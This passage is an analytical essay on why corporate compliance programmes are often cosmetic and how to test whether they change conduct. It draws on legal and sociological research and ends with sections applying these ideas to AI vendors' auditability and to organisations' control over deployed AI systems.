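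Even a company that monitors receives only part of the benefit. In another of Arlen and Kraakman's examples, monitoring cuts five cases to two and raises detection from one in five to one in three. Misconduct falls by three-fifths, but the company's expected fines fall by only a third. The company will therefore tend to spend less on monitoring than the public would want. Employees may also doubt that the company would report them when doing so brings it a fine, in which case monitoring deters fewer of them.

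Compliance credit can offset all this. With a 60 per cent reduction, the expected fine for a case under the effective programme is half of 40, or 20, the same as with no programme. If courts gave the credit only to programmes that worked, one that prevented just over 20 per cent of misconduct would be worth buying. A moderately good programme can therefore pay for itself with the same reduction that makes a cosmetic one profitable.

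Krawiec disagrees with Arlen and Kraakman about which effect is larger. Arlen and Kraakman think that even a badly specified duty to monitor will produce some monitoring, whereas strict liability may produce none. Krawiec thinks that such a duty mostly produces cosmetic programmes, which employees see through, and that strict liability needs only adjustments such as legal protection for a company's own audits. The example supports Krawiec if most available programmes prevent nearly all misconduct, because companies will then buy them even if they get no credit for them. It supports Arlen and Kraakman if most programmes prevent perhaps half of misconduct and courts are fairly good at rejecting cosmetic ones.

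### Whether courts can at least spot a sham

Aviram accepts, for the sake of argument, Krawiec's claims that courts cannot measure how well a programme works and that companies often profit from misconduct. He replies that a court can still use the Guidelines' criteria and common sense to recognise a programme that does nothing. A company therefore has to make its programme work to some degree, which reduces what it earns from misconduct. For some companies, the remaining misconduct will no longer be worth the penalties, and they will stop that too. Aviram thinks this is most likely where the most profitable misconduct is also the most conspicuous, because a court would notice a programme that ignored it.

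To test this, suppose that half of the cases in the example earn 15 and the other half earn 5. With the credit, the expected fine of 8 leaves a profit of 7 on each lucrative case and a loss of 3 on each of the others. If the court requires the programme to deal with the lucrative cases, the firm has no reason to tolerate the rest, and Aviram's argument holds. But if the court overlooks the lucrative cases, the firm can stop the others, show the court a programme that prevents half of all misconduct, and keep the profitable half. This second possibility seems at least as likely, since people hide misconduct and have most reason to hide what pays best.

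Companies can also buy something between a sham and a full programme. *Turning Corporate Compliance into Competitive Advantage* (Bird and Park, 2017) describes compliance as a continuum along which companies weigh its cost against the probability and size of the penalties. Suppose the firm can earn the credit by spending 1 on a programme that prevents 30 per cent of misconduct and leaves the probability of detection at 0.2. The firm makes 0.4, which is less than it would make from a successful sham but 3.4 more than from the effective programme. If a court rejected only shams, firms would adopt programmes of this kind, which are better than nothing but much worse than the one the firm would have chosen if there were no credit.

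The harassment cases suggest that courts are better at noticing a missing programme than a weak one. The employer that lost because it had no specific policy could have written one in an afternoon.

### Reputation

Customers and good job applicants can also punish a firm's misconduct by going elsewhere, and they don't have to follow the Sentencing Guidelines. Aviram notes that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen lost many of its clients after the Enron scandal, well before it suffered any legal penalty.

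In Aviram's example, a company called Acme gains $5 from misconduct. An effective programme costs $3 and stops the misconduct, while a sham costs $1 and does not. The fine is $10, or $5 if Acme has either programme. Acme also loses $6 in business and goodwill if it has no programme, and $3 if it has the sham, because only some people believe in it. Overall, Acme loses $11 with no programme, $4 with the sham and $3 with the effective programme. Without the public's reaction, the sham would have been the cheapest choice, with a loss of only $1.

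As Aviram says, the result depends heavily on the numbers. The sham is again the cheapest choice if the public's reaction to it costs Acme less than $2. He assumes, for simplicity, that the authorities always detect misconduct. His effective programme prevents all misconduct, so none remains for it to expose and Arlen's effect cannot arise.

The earlier example includes that effect, and reputation can still change which programme is cheapest there. Suppose each detected case also costs the firm a fixed amount in reputation, whichever programme it has. The firm bears that loss in one case in five with the cosmetic programme and in one in twenty with the effective one. If the loss is above 30, the effective programme becomes the cheapest choice even though the court gives credit to any programme. This threshold is three-quarters of the reduced fine of 40, so the public's reaction can cost the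 firm less than the court's fine and still change its choice.

The loss customers impose has to be larger when the programme is less effective. It has to exceed 55 for a programme that prevents 80 per cent of misconduct, and 130 for one that prevents 70 per cent. At 60 per cent or less, no loss is large enough, just as no fine was, because customers, like courts, punish the company for the misconduct they hear about, and they hear about more of it when the programme finds a lot.

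The loss also depends on who the victim is. Sears had overcharged its own customers, who could take their cars elsewhere. The scanner company's customers include the hospital officials it bribes, and they are unlikely to boycott it. Krawiec adds that a cosmetic programme may fool the market as well as the court. If having either programme halved the public's reaction, the original loss would have to exceed 60 instead of 30. Aviram concedes that private parties also make mistakes and that a company can avoid their punishment by only appearing to prevent misconduct.

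He also concludes that moving to strict liability, the rule Krawiec prefers, might change little, because the legal rule makes less difference the more a company fears for its reputation. He adds that legal protection for a company's audits would not reassure its customers, who may become more suspicious when it keeps the results secret. Both points seem right, but the first also weakens the case for credit, because a company with enough reputation at stake would buy the effective programme in the example whether or not the court rewarded it.

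### The value of reassurance

Aviram argues that a compliance programme can do some good even if it prevents nothing. People tend to overestimate dangers they can easily imagine, and they reinforce one another's fears. Corporate fraud is easy to imagine after films about crooked executives, or during economic downturns, when many companies disappoint their investors at once and accusations multiply. If the true risk of fraud is 5 per cent and investors believe it is 50, some will turn down suitable investments. A programme that calms them brings their estimate closer to the truth. Aviram calls this a placebo effect and thinks official approval strengthens it. He thinks the public would take a law that ignored compliance programmes as a sign that they do not work.

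Aviram limits this argument to cases where the public was too fearful to begin with, the public believes in the programme, and the programme does not displace a better remedy. To illustrate the first condition, he describes minority shareholders who correctly put their risk of mistreatment at 10 per cent. A reform cuts the risk to 9 per cent, but they think it is now 5 per cent and invest too much. He thinks this is unlikely because politicians and executives seldom reassure people about dangers that do not already frighten them.

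His percentages are hypothetical, and he does not measure how much investors overestimate fraud. Krawiec had considered a similar defence two years earlier, that Congress might have meant the ethics-code provisions of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as a cheap way to lure investors back into the stock market. She objected that this would require investors to be more naive than most theories of markets allow.

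The argument is also hard to reconcile with Aviram's reply about reputation. A sham programme reassures only people who cannot tell it from a working one, but reputation disciplines a company only if enough people can. Both groups may exist, as they do in the Acme example, but the larger one group is, the weaker the effect that depends on the other.

The worked example gives a rough idea of how much reassurance would have to be worth to justify keeping the credit. In the standard theory, lawmakers set a fine equal to the harm divided by the chance of detection, so a fine of 100 and a chance of 0.2 imply that each case does 20 of harm to other people. The effective programme prevents 18 of that and costs 1.5 more than the cosmetic one. If abolishing the credit made the firm switch to the effective programme but destroyed all the reassurance, keeping the credit would be worthwhile only if the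 reassurance were worth more than 16.5 per case, or more than 7.5 if the firm's lost gain counts as a loss to society. Aviram's argument is much stronger where abolishing the credit would leave the firm with no programme at all, as Arlen's effect makes possible. The harm is then 20 either way, and any reassurance worth more than 0.5 would cover the cost of the cosmetic programme.

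## Look for reasons other than penalties: legitimacy, imitation and professional interest

The firm in the worked example buys a cosmetic programme only to get a smaller fine. But organisations also adopt codes, committees and complaint procedures that no court has promised to reward. American employers set up grievance procedures before judges accepted them as a defence, and AI developers published their first safety frameworks before any law required one. Some of these organisations may want to look properly run, or may copy others because they don't know what the law expects. Their advisers also earn a living from compliance. Where these motives are strong, abolishing compliance credit will not get rid of cosmetic programmes.

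### Structure adopted for legitimacy

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, distinguish an organisation's formal structure from its daily work. The formal structure is the chart of offices, departments and programmes, along with the goals and policies that connect them. Most theorists had assumed that organisations build formal structures because these are the best way to coordinate complicated work. But researchers kept finding organisations where employees broke the rules, managers did not carry out decisions, and inspection was too vague to reveal much. If a formal structure often fails to control the work, the need for control cannot fully explain why organisations keep adding to it.

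Meyer and Rowan think that organisations also adopt structures because society regards those structures as proper. They call the beliefs behind this myths, though the beliefs may be true. People take it for granted that a safety department is the right way to pursue safety, whatever its effect on accidents. When safety and pollution became public issues, specialists and standard programmes appeared, and organisations brought them in. An organisation with the expected structures gains support and is more likely to survive, whether or not the structures work, while one without them may look negligent.

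Strictly following such a structure can interfere with the work. Organisations deal with this by decoupling, which means adopting a formal structure while leaving daily work and decisions unchanged. Close inspection would expose the gap between the structure and the work, so they inspect less and rely on confidence and good faith. At the scanner company, the compliance office might count the employees who finish the January course and assume they now follow the code.

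The managers of such a company may sincerely believe in its programme. If they do, an overseer who looks for bad faith will find none, even though the programme is as hollow as one bought to reduce fines. Legitimacy and penalties also overlap. Meyer and Rowan count the courts' ideas of negligence among the sources of accepted structure, and say that using accepted techniques helps an organisation avoid negligence claims. Their article is theoretical, so the evidence for it has to come from later research.

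Imitation can spread a structure even without outside pressure. DiMaggio and Powell (1983) argued that organisations in a highly structured field often become more alike because each tries to deal rationally with uncertainty. A compliance director who does not know what a regulator will accept can copy a larger competitor's code. Copying takes little effort, and if the code proves inadequate, the director can say that everyone else had the same one. Once enough companies have copied the code, others take it for an industry standard even though nobody has tested whether it works.

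### From a vague law to an accepted defence

The sociologist Lauren Edelman used similar ideas to explain how American employers responded to discrimination law. Her account has four steps:

1. *Congress passes a broad law.* The civil rights laws of the 1960s forbade discrimination but did not say which internal procedures would satisfy them.
2. *Employers and their advisers invent a response.* Managers could no longer be sure that their usual ways of disciplining and dismissing people were acceptable. Personnel specialists and lawyers recommended a formal grievance procedure, which gives employees without a union something like a hearing.
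3. *The response spreads.* Employers see others adopting the procedure and come to regard it as part of being a fair employer.
4. *Courts accept it.* A judge who has to decide whether an employer took reasonable care looks at what other employers do, and finds grievance procedures everywhere.

By the end, the organisations that the law was meant to regulate have helped to decide what it requires. Sociologists call this legal endogeneity.

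Edelman (1990), in *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, compared how quickly different employers expanded their employees' formal rights. Three characteristics explained the differences: how close the organisation was to the public sphere, how many employees it had, and how far it had made personnel work a separate function. She interprets all three as making an employer more vulnerable to pressure about how it ought to treat people. But a large employer also has more employees who might sue, so it gains more from a legal defence. And if personnel is a separate department, its staff become more important with each new procedure. Her results are therefore better evidence of which employers expanded these rights first than of why they did so.

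The evidence for the fourth step comes from a 1999 study, cited by Krawiec, in which Edelman and colleagues found that grievance procedures had spread among employers before the courts recognised them as a defence. Personnel professionals had been telling employers that a procedure would protect them from liability for harassment, which was wrong at the time. The Supreme Court made the advice correct in 1998 by including complaint procedures in a new defence. Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly, who studied the same history, also concluded that companies had followed their personnel professionals and that the courts had then followed the companies.

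Nobody had to show at any step that the procedure reduced harassment. Judges could treat its popularity as a sign of care, although it had become popular partly because of mistaken legal advice. This example covers one procedure in one country, and a common practice may still be a good one. But a regulator who defines due care as industry practice risks approving practices that the industry adopted for convenience.

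### What outside pressure produces

Some parts of a programme are easier to decouple than others. The scanner company can publish a code or appoint an ethics officer without changing a single sales target. If it made honest dealing a condition of promotion, its regional directors would have to treat their best salespeople differently.

Weaver, Treviño and Cochran (1999), in *Integrated and Decoupled Corporate Social Performance*, used survey and archival data to study corporate ethics programmes. They expected outside pressure to encourage the parts of a programme that a company can easily decouple from its everyday work, and top managers' commitment to encourage both those parts and the ones integrated into that work. Their data generally supported this.

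If the finding is right, a code of conduct is weak evidence of a company's motives, because companies may adopt one under pressure or out of commitment. The integrated parts of a programme are better evidence of commitment. Data of this kind cannot easily establish whether the commitment or the programme came first, since managers may also become more committed after working in a company with a serious programme. The finding still suggests that general demands for companies to take ethics seriously will mostly produce more codes and ethics officers. An overseer who wants different promotion decisions would do better to ask for them directly and then check who was promoted.

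### Who gains from the arrangement

In Krawiec's explanation, powerful groups prefer weak rules, whereas Meyer and Rowan's theory and Edelman's don't require anyone to want them. She draws on a branch of public choice theory, which applies economic reasoning to politics. According to this branch, well-organised groups obtain benefits from government and leave the costs to people too scattered to resist, such as consumers.

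Business groups often defeat laws they consider onerous. Krawiec suggests that they let lawmakers make companies liable for their employees' misconduct because compliance credit makes the liability tolerable. A compliance programme is expensive, but far less so than changing how the company does business or paying damages. When public anger makes some regulation inevitable, companies can accept heavier liability in exchange for a "safe harbour", a rule that protects those with the right programme. Such anger is especially likely when scandals break in a weak economy, as they did before the securities laws of 1933 and 1934 and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Business groups, including the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, lobbied hard for the compliance credit in the Sentencing Guidelines.

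Lawyers, consultants, trainers and in-house compliance staff gain income and status from the same rules. Krawiec cites studies showing that legal and management journals exaggerated both the threat of wrongful-dismissal suits and the protection that grievance procedures gave against harassment claims. These professionals had less need to lobby than the companies did, because employers followed their advice and courts treated the result as the industry standard. Their advice also suited managers, because a new procedure interferes less with their decisions than a change in business practice would. Lawmakers could show the public that they had acted. Krawiec thinks the system may be an equilibrium among the three groups, with none of them having much reason to change it.

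The lobbying over the Guidelines is the best evidence for this, because it shows companies asking for the credit. The evidence about professionals is more ambiguous, because people who profit from a rule did not necessarily cause it and may exaggerate risks in good faith. A lawyer is likely to lose a client after failing to warn them about a lawsuit, but may keep the client after warning about ten that never come.

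The legal scholar Vikramaditya Khanna, whom Krawiec also cites, asked why business had not secured a safe harbour from criminal liability. If companies were as influential as public choice theory implies, they might have got rid of the strict rule of 1909. Khanna also suggested that executives may favour company liability because it makes their own prosecution less likely. Shareholders would then pay for the managers' protection, which is a traditional principal-agent problem. Krawiec claims only that public choice may explain part of the law's reliance on compliance programmes.

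### Separating the explanations

Public choice theory mainly explains where compliance credit came from. Once the credit exists, a company that responds to it is still calculating its penalties. The other accounts make different predictions about what companies will do:

| What to observe | Penalty calculation | Legitimacy or imitation | Advisers' influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| When firms adopt a programme | After the law offers credit for it | After competitors adopt it or the public comes to expect it | After they hire specialists or consultants |
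| Which firms have similar programmes | Those with similar gains and risks | Those in the same industry, whatever their risks | Those with the same advisers |
| What happens if the credit ends | Firms drop cosmetic programmes | Firms keep them | Firms keep them while advisers recommend them |
| Controls on misconduct that only harms the firm | Usually effective | Often as hollow as the rest | Whatever the advisers sell |

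An overseer can check the last row inside a single company. A calculating scanner company would audit its purchasing properly to stop kickbacks, but neglect bribery by its sales staff. If the company's purchasing audits are as superficial as its checks on sales staff, the fine for bribery is probably not the main reason for its weak programme.

Employers adopted grievance procedures before the courts gave them any protection for doing so, but their advisers had told them that the protection existed. Early adoption does not by itself show that employers had reasons other than penalties, because an employer who believed the advice was still weighing penalties and had overestimated the benefit. To rule out this explanation, a researcher would need records of what managers believed at the time, or a group of employers who adopted the procedure knowing that it would not help them in court.

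A change in the law would provide a better test. Suppose one state stopped giving credit for compliance programmes while its neighbour continued. If companies in the first state kept their cosmetic programmes, that would support the view that they have them for legitimacy or because advisers recommend them. But it could also reflect inertia, since dismissing the compliance officer attracts attention. Whether new companies adopted such programmes would be more informative, because they have no existing programme to keep.

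The results would also help an overseer choose a remedy. A calculating company will respond to larger fines or a smaller credit. A company that copies others needs a better programme to copy, and one that relies on advisers will change when regulators convince the advisers that superficial programmes no longer pass. Many companies probably have several motives. A consultant may propose a hotline because other clients have one, and the finance director may approve it because it could reduce a fine.

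### Proxy compliance in the sale of AI systems

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, apply these questions to companies that sell AI systems. They want to explain why documentation and standard tests have become common while harms persist. Their model has a vendor that makes the system and a deployer, such as a hospital or bank, that uses it.

The vendor moves first and chooses levels of auditability and mitigation. Auditability, *t*, is a number from 0 to 1 for how easily others can examine the system. Mitigation, *e*, is how much the vendor reduces the probability of harm, from *θ* to *θ* − *e*. Both cost money, and each further improvement costs more than the last.

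The deployer buys the system only if its auditability meets a floor set by procurement rules or certification. It then chooses how much monitoring, *m*, to do. Monitoring is worthwhile only if the deployer can use what it finds, for instance to obtain compensation or to threaten to leave. A higher cost of switching vendors, *s*, weakens that threat, so the deployer monitors less.

A regulator can penalise harm only with evidence, which appears with a probability *p* that rises with both auditability and monitoring. Independent audits add a further amount of exposure, *Δ*, which the vendor cannot control. If *F* stands for the overall scale of the penalty, then:

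expected penalty = *F* × (*θ* − *e*) × (*p* + *Δ*)

In equilibrium, the vendor sets auditability at the floor because anything more would cost money and produce evidence against the vendor, which is Arlen's perverse effect in a new setting. The vendor then mitigates until the next improvement would cost more than it saves in expected penalties. Burnat and Davidson call the result proxy compliance if auditability is at the floor and mitigation is below the social optimum. This happens when the floor is low, penalties are weak, there are no independent audits, and switching is costly enough.

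In their numerical example, harm has a probability of 0.6 without mitigation, the floor is 0.2, and it would be best for society to prevent all the harm. The model then gives these results:

| Setting | Switching cost | Audit exposure | Mitigation | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly switching, no independent audit | 9 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier switching only | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
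| Easier switching and independent audit | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0 |

Easier switching helps but cannot solve the problem by itself. Even if switching cost nothing, the probability of harm under the same equations would be about 0.21. Independent audits, which provide evidence the vendor doesn't control, end proxy compliance in the example once *Δ* reaches about 0.42, whatever the cost of switching. Without them, buyers would have to raise the access floor from 0.2 to about 0.92 to get the same result, because the vendor never exceeds the floor by choice. The vendor would also have to find the sale still worthwhile.

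The figures illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates from data. The model has only one vendor and one period, so the vendor cannot build or lose a reputation. Burnat and Davidson warn that independent audits can themselves become ceremonial, because auditors and the companies they examine may share an interest in looking rigorous. A captured auditor would add little to *Δ*, even if it published many reports.

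Although they cite research on legitimacy, the vendor in their model behaves much like the firm in the penalty calculation. It provides documentation because buyers require it and reduces harm because penalties make that worthwhile. The model takes this minimum requirement as given, so it does not explain why buyers would accept one that protects them so poorly. Edelman's account suggests that buyers and regulators may base their standards on what vendors already supply.

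The model predicts that as customers become more dependent on a vendor, the vendor's documentation will stay the same while its mitigation falls. It also predicts that when regulators or outside researchers gain independent access, the gap between the performance a vendor reports and the performance they measure will narrow. Researchers could test both predictions, but not easily, because the sectors with the best audits may also be those with the greatest risks.

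### When more governance might mean less control

Decoupled structures may waste money, but they leave the work much as it was. Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, proposes that adding formal governance can weaken actual control in organisations that use complex AI systems. Frimpong uses "control" to mean the ability to change a system, limit what it does or stop it.

A bank that uses AI to decide on loans could lose control of the system in four ways that Frimpong identifies. The bank's technology, compliance, legal and data teams might each oversee part of the system, with nobody clearly able to switch it off (fragmentation of authority). The bank might set up an ethics committee that has no power to block anything (symbolic governance expansion). It might depend on outside vendors whose updates it cannot inspect, although it remains responsible for the loans (externalisation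 of control). And when the system starts to reject good applicants, each team might wait for another to act because the team lacks clear authority or fears liability (authority paralysis).

Frimpong offers one proposition for each mechanism and two more. The fifth is that organisations are more likely to lose control if they add formal governance without concentrating the authority to act. The sixth is that the effect is stronger where the AI is complex, the organisation depends heavily on vendors, and the people responsible for governance have little power. Frimpong presents all six as exploratory and says the hypothesis needs systematic testing.

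The fifth proposition will be difficult to test. Organisations with complex AI systems are likely to face more regulation and to find their systems harder to control, so heavier regulation and weaker control would occur together even if regulation did no harm. The proposition is also close to being true by definition, because Frimpong lists a low concentration of authority among the signs that an organisation has lost control, so a researcher would have to measure authority and control separately.

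One way to test the hypothesis would be to run drills in which banks have to suspend a faulty lending system. The drills would be run before and after a new rule takes effect, and would include banks that the rule does not cover for comparison. If the banks under the rule added committees and became slower to suspend the system, that would support the hypothesis. If they added committees and their speed did not change, ordinary decoupling would be enough to explain the result.

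## Test whether the programme changes conduct

A programme may be weak because the company profits from misconduct, because it copied a competitor's code, or because its managers never looked closely at it. An overseer who cannot tell which reason applies can still ask whether employees break the rules less often than they would without the programme. Few researchers have measured this, and companies often have good reasons not to measure it.

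### What the early studies found

Krawiec reviewed the evidence in 2005 and found only three large studies of the measures that the Sentencing Guidelines recommend. None showed that these measures reduce illegal conduct.

M. Cash Mathews counted the civil and administrative actions that four federal agencies took against 485 corporations between 1973 and 1980. The counts were only weakly related to whether a corporation had a code of conduct or ways of enforcing it. Corporations whose codes mentioned the company's reputation, or required employees to sign statements that they had complied, tended to have more violations. Mathews suggested that executives of law-abiding companies may feel less need to convince others of their good reputation. The data end eleven years before the Guidelines took effect, so the programmes were probably simpler than later ones.

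In 2002, Marie McKendall and colleagues tested the Guidelines' assumptions more directly by following firms over time and comparing their programmes with their violations of federal workplace-safety rules. Firms with the recommended measures had no fewer violations, and had more wilful and repeated ones. Senior managers are more likely to know about these, so the researchers suspected that some firms use programmes to hide managers' involvement or reduce the penalties for it. An earlier study by McKendall and John Wagner also found no benefit.

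Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly examined whether diversity measures changed the odds that women and Black employees held management jobs, using a survey of more than 800 employers and annual federal data on their workforces from 1971 to 1999. Diversity training generally did not improve those odds, and it tended to lower them for women. Training was associated with better odds for white women among government contractors, which have legal duties to recruit women and minorities, but with worse odds for both white and Black women among other employers. Affirmative action plans, diversity committees and staff responsible for diversity were more effective than training. The researchers concluded that some of these structures can work if the law also holds the employer to account.

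Research on codes of conduct alone is weaker. Studies that found a benefit often asked people whether they thought codes mattered, or gave them imaginary dilemmas to solve. Many studies that found no benefit had the same faults. In one, employees could not name an occasion when a code had changed anyone's behaviour, and said they had never consulted their own.

### Why violations and programmes go together

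A cosmetic programme could explain why firms with more measures had more violations. But the same pattern could appear if the programmes worked.

Firms often adopt programmes because they are in trouble. Courts ordered 530 organisations to create programmes as part of their sentences between 2002 and 2016, according to Sentencing Commission data cited in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corporate Compliance Programs* (Soltes, 2018). A researcher who surveyed those organisations would find programmes wherever there had been crimes. Repeated safety violations raise the same problem, because the earlier violation gives the firm a reason to adopt a programme. Following firms over time helps to show whether the programme or the violations came first, but it cannot rule out that managers adopted the programme because they expected trouble.

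Better detection can also make a good programme look harmful. Suppose a firm has 100 violations a year and records 10 of them. It then introduces a programme that prevents 40 and uncovers half of the remaining 60. Recorded violations triple to 30, although actual violations have fallen by 40 per cent. This matters most for studies that rely on a firm's own records, and less for McKendall's study, because a government agency cited the violations. Even then, an inspector could find more of them by using good internal records.

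Kalev and colleagues largely avoid the problem of detection by studying the composition of management, which is easy to observe. Their annual data also cover the years before an employer adopted a measure. However, the composition of management is only indirect evidence of discrimination, and employers that expected lawsuits may have been the most eager to start training.

This means the correlations are weak evidence of harm, and the programmes could have had a real benefit even where the results show no effect. It does not show that the programmes worked.

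### Whether later research changes the verdict

Krawiec concluded that defenders of compliance programmes had the burden of proving that the programmes reduce misconduct, and had not met it. In *Testing Compliance* (2020), the legal scholars Garrett and Mitchell think the evidence still supports a negative verdict on programmes that aim to protect workers and promote diversity. They cite a 2009 review by Elizabeth Paluck and Donald Green, who examined a wide range of measures against prejudice and could not say which worked on average. Garrett and Mitchell also report little evidence that employers responded to the Supreme Court's 1998 harassment rulings with measures that worked.

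Outside pressure has a somewhat better record. Kalev and Dobbin found that federal compliance reviews of government contractors raised the number of minority employees, though less in the 1980s than in the 1970s. In these reviews, officials look for personnel practices that cause discrimination and try to change them, and their agency can bar an employer from government contracts. This is evidence for enforcement, but it does not show that employers' own programmes would have achieved the same without it.

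Internal whistleblowing systems are hard to study because the obvious measure, the number of calls, is ambiguous. Soltes points out that a hotline may get few calls because there is little misconduct or because employees are afraid to call. He proposes a statistical model that relates the number of calls in each period to factors such as workforce size and how easy the hotline is to reach. The remaining variation should then reflect changes in misconduct, but it could also reflect anything the model leaves out, such as a film about a whistleblower or the departure of a feared manager. A rise in calls is therefore poor evidence by itself that employees trust the hotline more or that misconduct has increased.

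There is even less evidence on programmes against bribery, fraud and money laundering. The weaker version of Krawiec's claim holds, that nobody has shown the usual programmes to work. Showing that they do not work would require better studies, and companies and regulators hold most of the data needed for them.

### The compliance trap

Firms invest in compliance but avoid testing it because the results could be used against them, a situation Garrett and Mitchell call the compliance trap. (Christine Parker, another legal scholar, had earlier used the same name for a different problem.) Regulators and outside watchdogs have their own reasons for leaving the programmes untested.

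When a firm tests its programme, the results can become evidence for prosecutors and plaintiffs, which is the perverse effect Arlen describes. One guide for lawyers includes a compliance questionnaire that tells the client to make no notes and to show it to nobody but a lawyer. Employers sometimes study whether their anti-discrimination policies work, but mostly after someone has sued them, because the law then protects work done to prepare a defence from disclosure.

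Compliance staff also have personal reasons not to test the programme. A test may show that the course they chose achieved nothing, and they may have no budget to replace it. Employees may also resent being watched. It is safer for compliance staff to teach general principles, investigate complaints as they arrive, and adjust the course afterwards.

Prosecutors can demand tests when they settle a case, but seldom do. Of 254 agreements they made with companies between 2001 and 2012 instead of going to trial, only 54 required the company to evaluate whether its programme worked. The federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law did no better. Garrett and Mitchell found that many of the agency's settlements they sampled from 1999 to 2009 prescribed measures like those its own expert witnesses had criticised. An agency can announce a tough settlement at no risk, but if it tested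 the measures, it might learn that the settlement had achieved nothing.

Some regulators may also not know what to ask for. Soltes describes a compliance officer at a financial firm that the Justice Department had punished. She had shortened the firm's training and asked the Department what it thought of the new version. She said the Department would tell her only that the training had to be effective.

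Campaign groups and victims' lawyers usually have to sue to see a company's data, and the threat of a lawsuit discourages the company from collecting it. Legal protection for test results might change that, but these groups tend to oppose such protection because companies could use it to hide wrongdoing.

Soltes cites a survey in which 70 per cent of firms tried to measure the effect of their programmes. Only half of those, or about a third of all firms surveyed, were reasonably confident that they did it properly.

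To see what large companies tell the public, Garrett and Mitchell had two research assistants search the websites of the Fortune 100, the hundred largest American companies by revenue. They found 81 codes of conduct, 76 descriptions of training and 77 explanations of where to send an anonymous report. Ninety companies also described some way of auditing or assessing compliance, but almost all of them meant only that anyone could report a breach and a committee could investigate it. A few described risk assessments, and others surveyed their employees. Companies may run better tests in private, but Garrett and Mitchell say the chief compliance officers and lawyers they have spoken to generally do not know of any.

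### The dispute over the Siemens reports

The German engineering company Siemens pleaded guilty in 2008 to breaking American anti-bribery law, after paying more than $1.4 billion in bribes to officials around the world. It agreed to pay $1.6 billion in fines in the United States and Germany and to accept two outside monitors for four years. The monitors could read its records, visit its offices rather than rely on managers' accounts, interview employees and test its compliance systems. They wrote an initial assessment and then annual reports. By the end, Siemens had a new programme, which it described as a benchmark for its industry.

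In 2014 a group of reporters asked the government to release the monitors' reports under the Freedom of Information Act. The Justice Department refused, saying that the reports described Siemens's operations in detail and that future monitors would get less candid answers if companies expected publication. It also adopted Siemens's objection that the reports would give competitors a "free roadmap" to an effective programme for which Siemens had paid heavily.

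The judge accepted that much of the material was commercial and exempt from release, but ordered Siemens to hand over documents for the court to examine in private.

The worry about candour is reasonable, and Siemens had an ordinary commercial reason to protect what it had bought. Garrett and Mitchell find the Department's position harder to defend, because it should want other companies to copy whatever prevents bribery. The case also shows that the trap can persist even when a programme is seriously examined. The monitors had the power to test the programme, but other companies could not learn from the results, and the public could not check whether the programme deserved its reputation. Siemens valued the reports, but that does not settle whether the reputation was deserved, since the company had an interest in calling its programme a success.

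### A duty to test, with protection for the results

Garrett and Mitchell propose to remove the danger of testing and make it compulsory. Companies, starting with those that are publicly traded, would report regularly to the federal government on how they had tested their programmes and what they had found. A company could choose its own compliance measures but would have to disclose its method, the outcomes it measured and its data. The report would contain summary statistics but no details of individual incidents. A company that filed nothing, or made wilfully false statements, could be fined or lose its government contracts or stock-exchange listing.

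In return, the reports would stay confidential. Regulators could not use them in enforcement, and nobody could use them as evidence against the company except to enforce the duty to report. The company could still publish its results or use them to claim compliance credit.

Such a privilege could hide wrongdoing. In 1978 a federal court refused to protect an employer's self-critical analysis in a discrimination case because it feared that plaintiffs would lose the best evidence of the employer's intent. Garrett and Mitchell's plan would at least require a company to run a test before it got any protection. But the plan would also protect evidence related to the reviews that a company carries out for its report, so a company could try to relabel an awkward investigation as one of these reviews. A legislator could reduce this danger by protecting only the test data and leaving ordinary business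 records open. Prosecutors could then still find the scanner company's bribes in its payment records, even if they could not see how many test payments its staff had missed.

Easy tests may be a bigger problem, because a company could run one every year, describe it truthfully and satisfy the law. A regulator who read the report would recognise the test as worthless but could not act, so the duty would need a minimum standard for what counts as a test. An American statute also could not bind foreign courts, which matters to companies like Siemens that answer to prosecutors in more than one country.

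Garrett and Mitchell's third proposal is for companies with similar risks to form "compliance cartels" and share what they learn. American defence contractors formed one in the 1980s after a series of procurement scandals. Siemens later started another and promised to tell a competitor's management if it heard that the competitor's agents had broken the shared rules. Sharing results would make testing cheaper, and ten firms together can run a much larger test than one. But companies can also use these groups to agree on a low standard. Soltes notes that the defence contractors liked regulating themselves partly because it gave them more control and spared them outside disruption.

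### How to test a programme

Soltes divides the purpose of a programme into preventing misconduct, detecting it, and aligning the company's activities with the law through suitable policies and discipline. He would call a programme minimally effective if it had at least one measure for each purpose and rigorous evidence that each measure worked. A company with a busy hotline and no training would fail, and so would one with both but no evidence for either. Garrett and Mitchell add practical ways of obtaining the evidence. Together their advice suggests five steps:

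1. *Name the conduct to be reduced.* The scanner company should choose something it could count, such as payments to hospital purchasing officials, rather than a goal like a culture of integrity. Long lists do not help. In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services held a meeting on measuring compliance in health care that produced 582 possible measures.

2. *Find a baseline.* Without a measurement from before the programme, a good result may only show that the problem was small to begin with. For training, Soltes suggests testing employees before and after, with questions drawn at random from the same bank so that the later test is not easier. The company should test them again weeks or months later to see what they remember.

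3. *Choose a measure that the tested unit cannot set.* The American bank Wachovia tuned its software for finding suspicious transactions to produce fewer than 100 alerts a month, because it lacked the staff to review more. Anyone who judged the bank by its alerts would have been reading its staffing level. Companies can also choose which half of a figure to show. Nine employees disciplined in a year sounds strict if there were nine violations, but not if there were fifty and the nine were all junior.

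4. *Plant test cases or stagger the introduction.* A planted case is a staged violation or temptation whose right answer the tester knows. California's undercover cars at Sears were planted cases. A company can also introduce a measure in some offices before others and compare them over the same months, so that a change affecting all of them does not look like a result of the programme.

5. *Decide in advance what counts as failure.* Managers who see the results first can nearly always find a standard that the programme meets. The decision should be in writing, and it should say what will happen if the programme fails.

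Planted cases work only if employees cannot recognise them. The Houston Forensic Science Center, which tests evidence for the police, made a game of spotting them. Analysts who guessed correctly won a coffee-shop gift card, and those who guessed wrongly paid the chief executive a dollar. The laboratory soon learned what gave the tests away and corrected it.

Tests can also measure conduct directly. Soltes describes two investment banks that gave new analysts an exam on their training and forbade them to look up answers online. The analysts knew that anyone who failed could retake it. More than twenty looked up answers anyway, on company computers, and lost their jobs. The exam identified people who broke an easy rule under little pressure, but it could not show whether the training had any effect because there was no untrained group for comparison.

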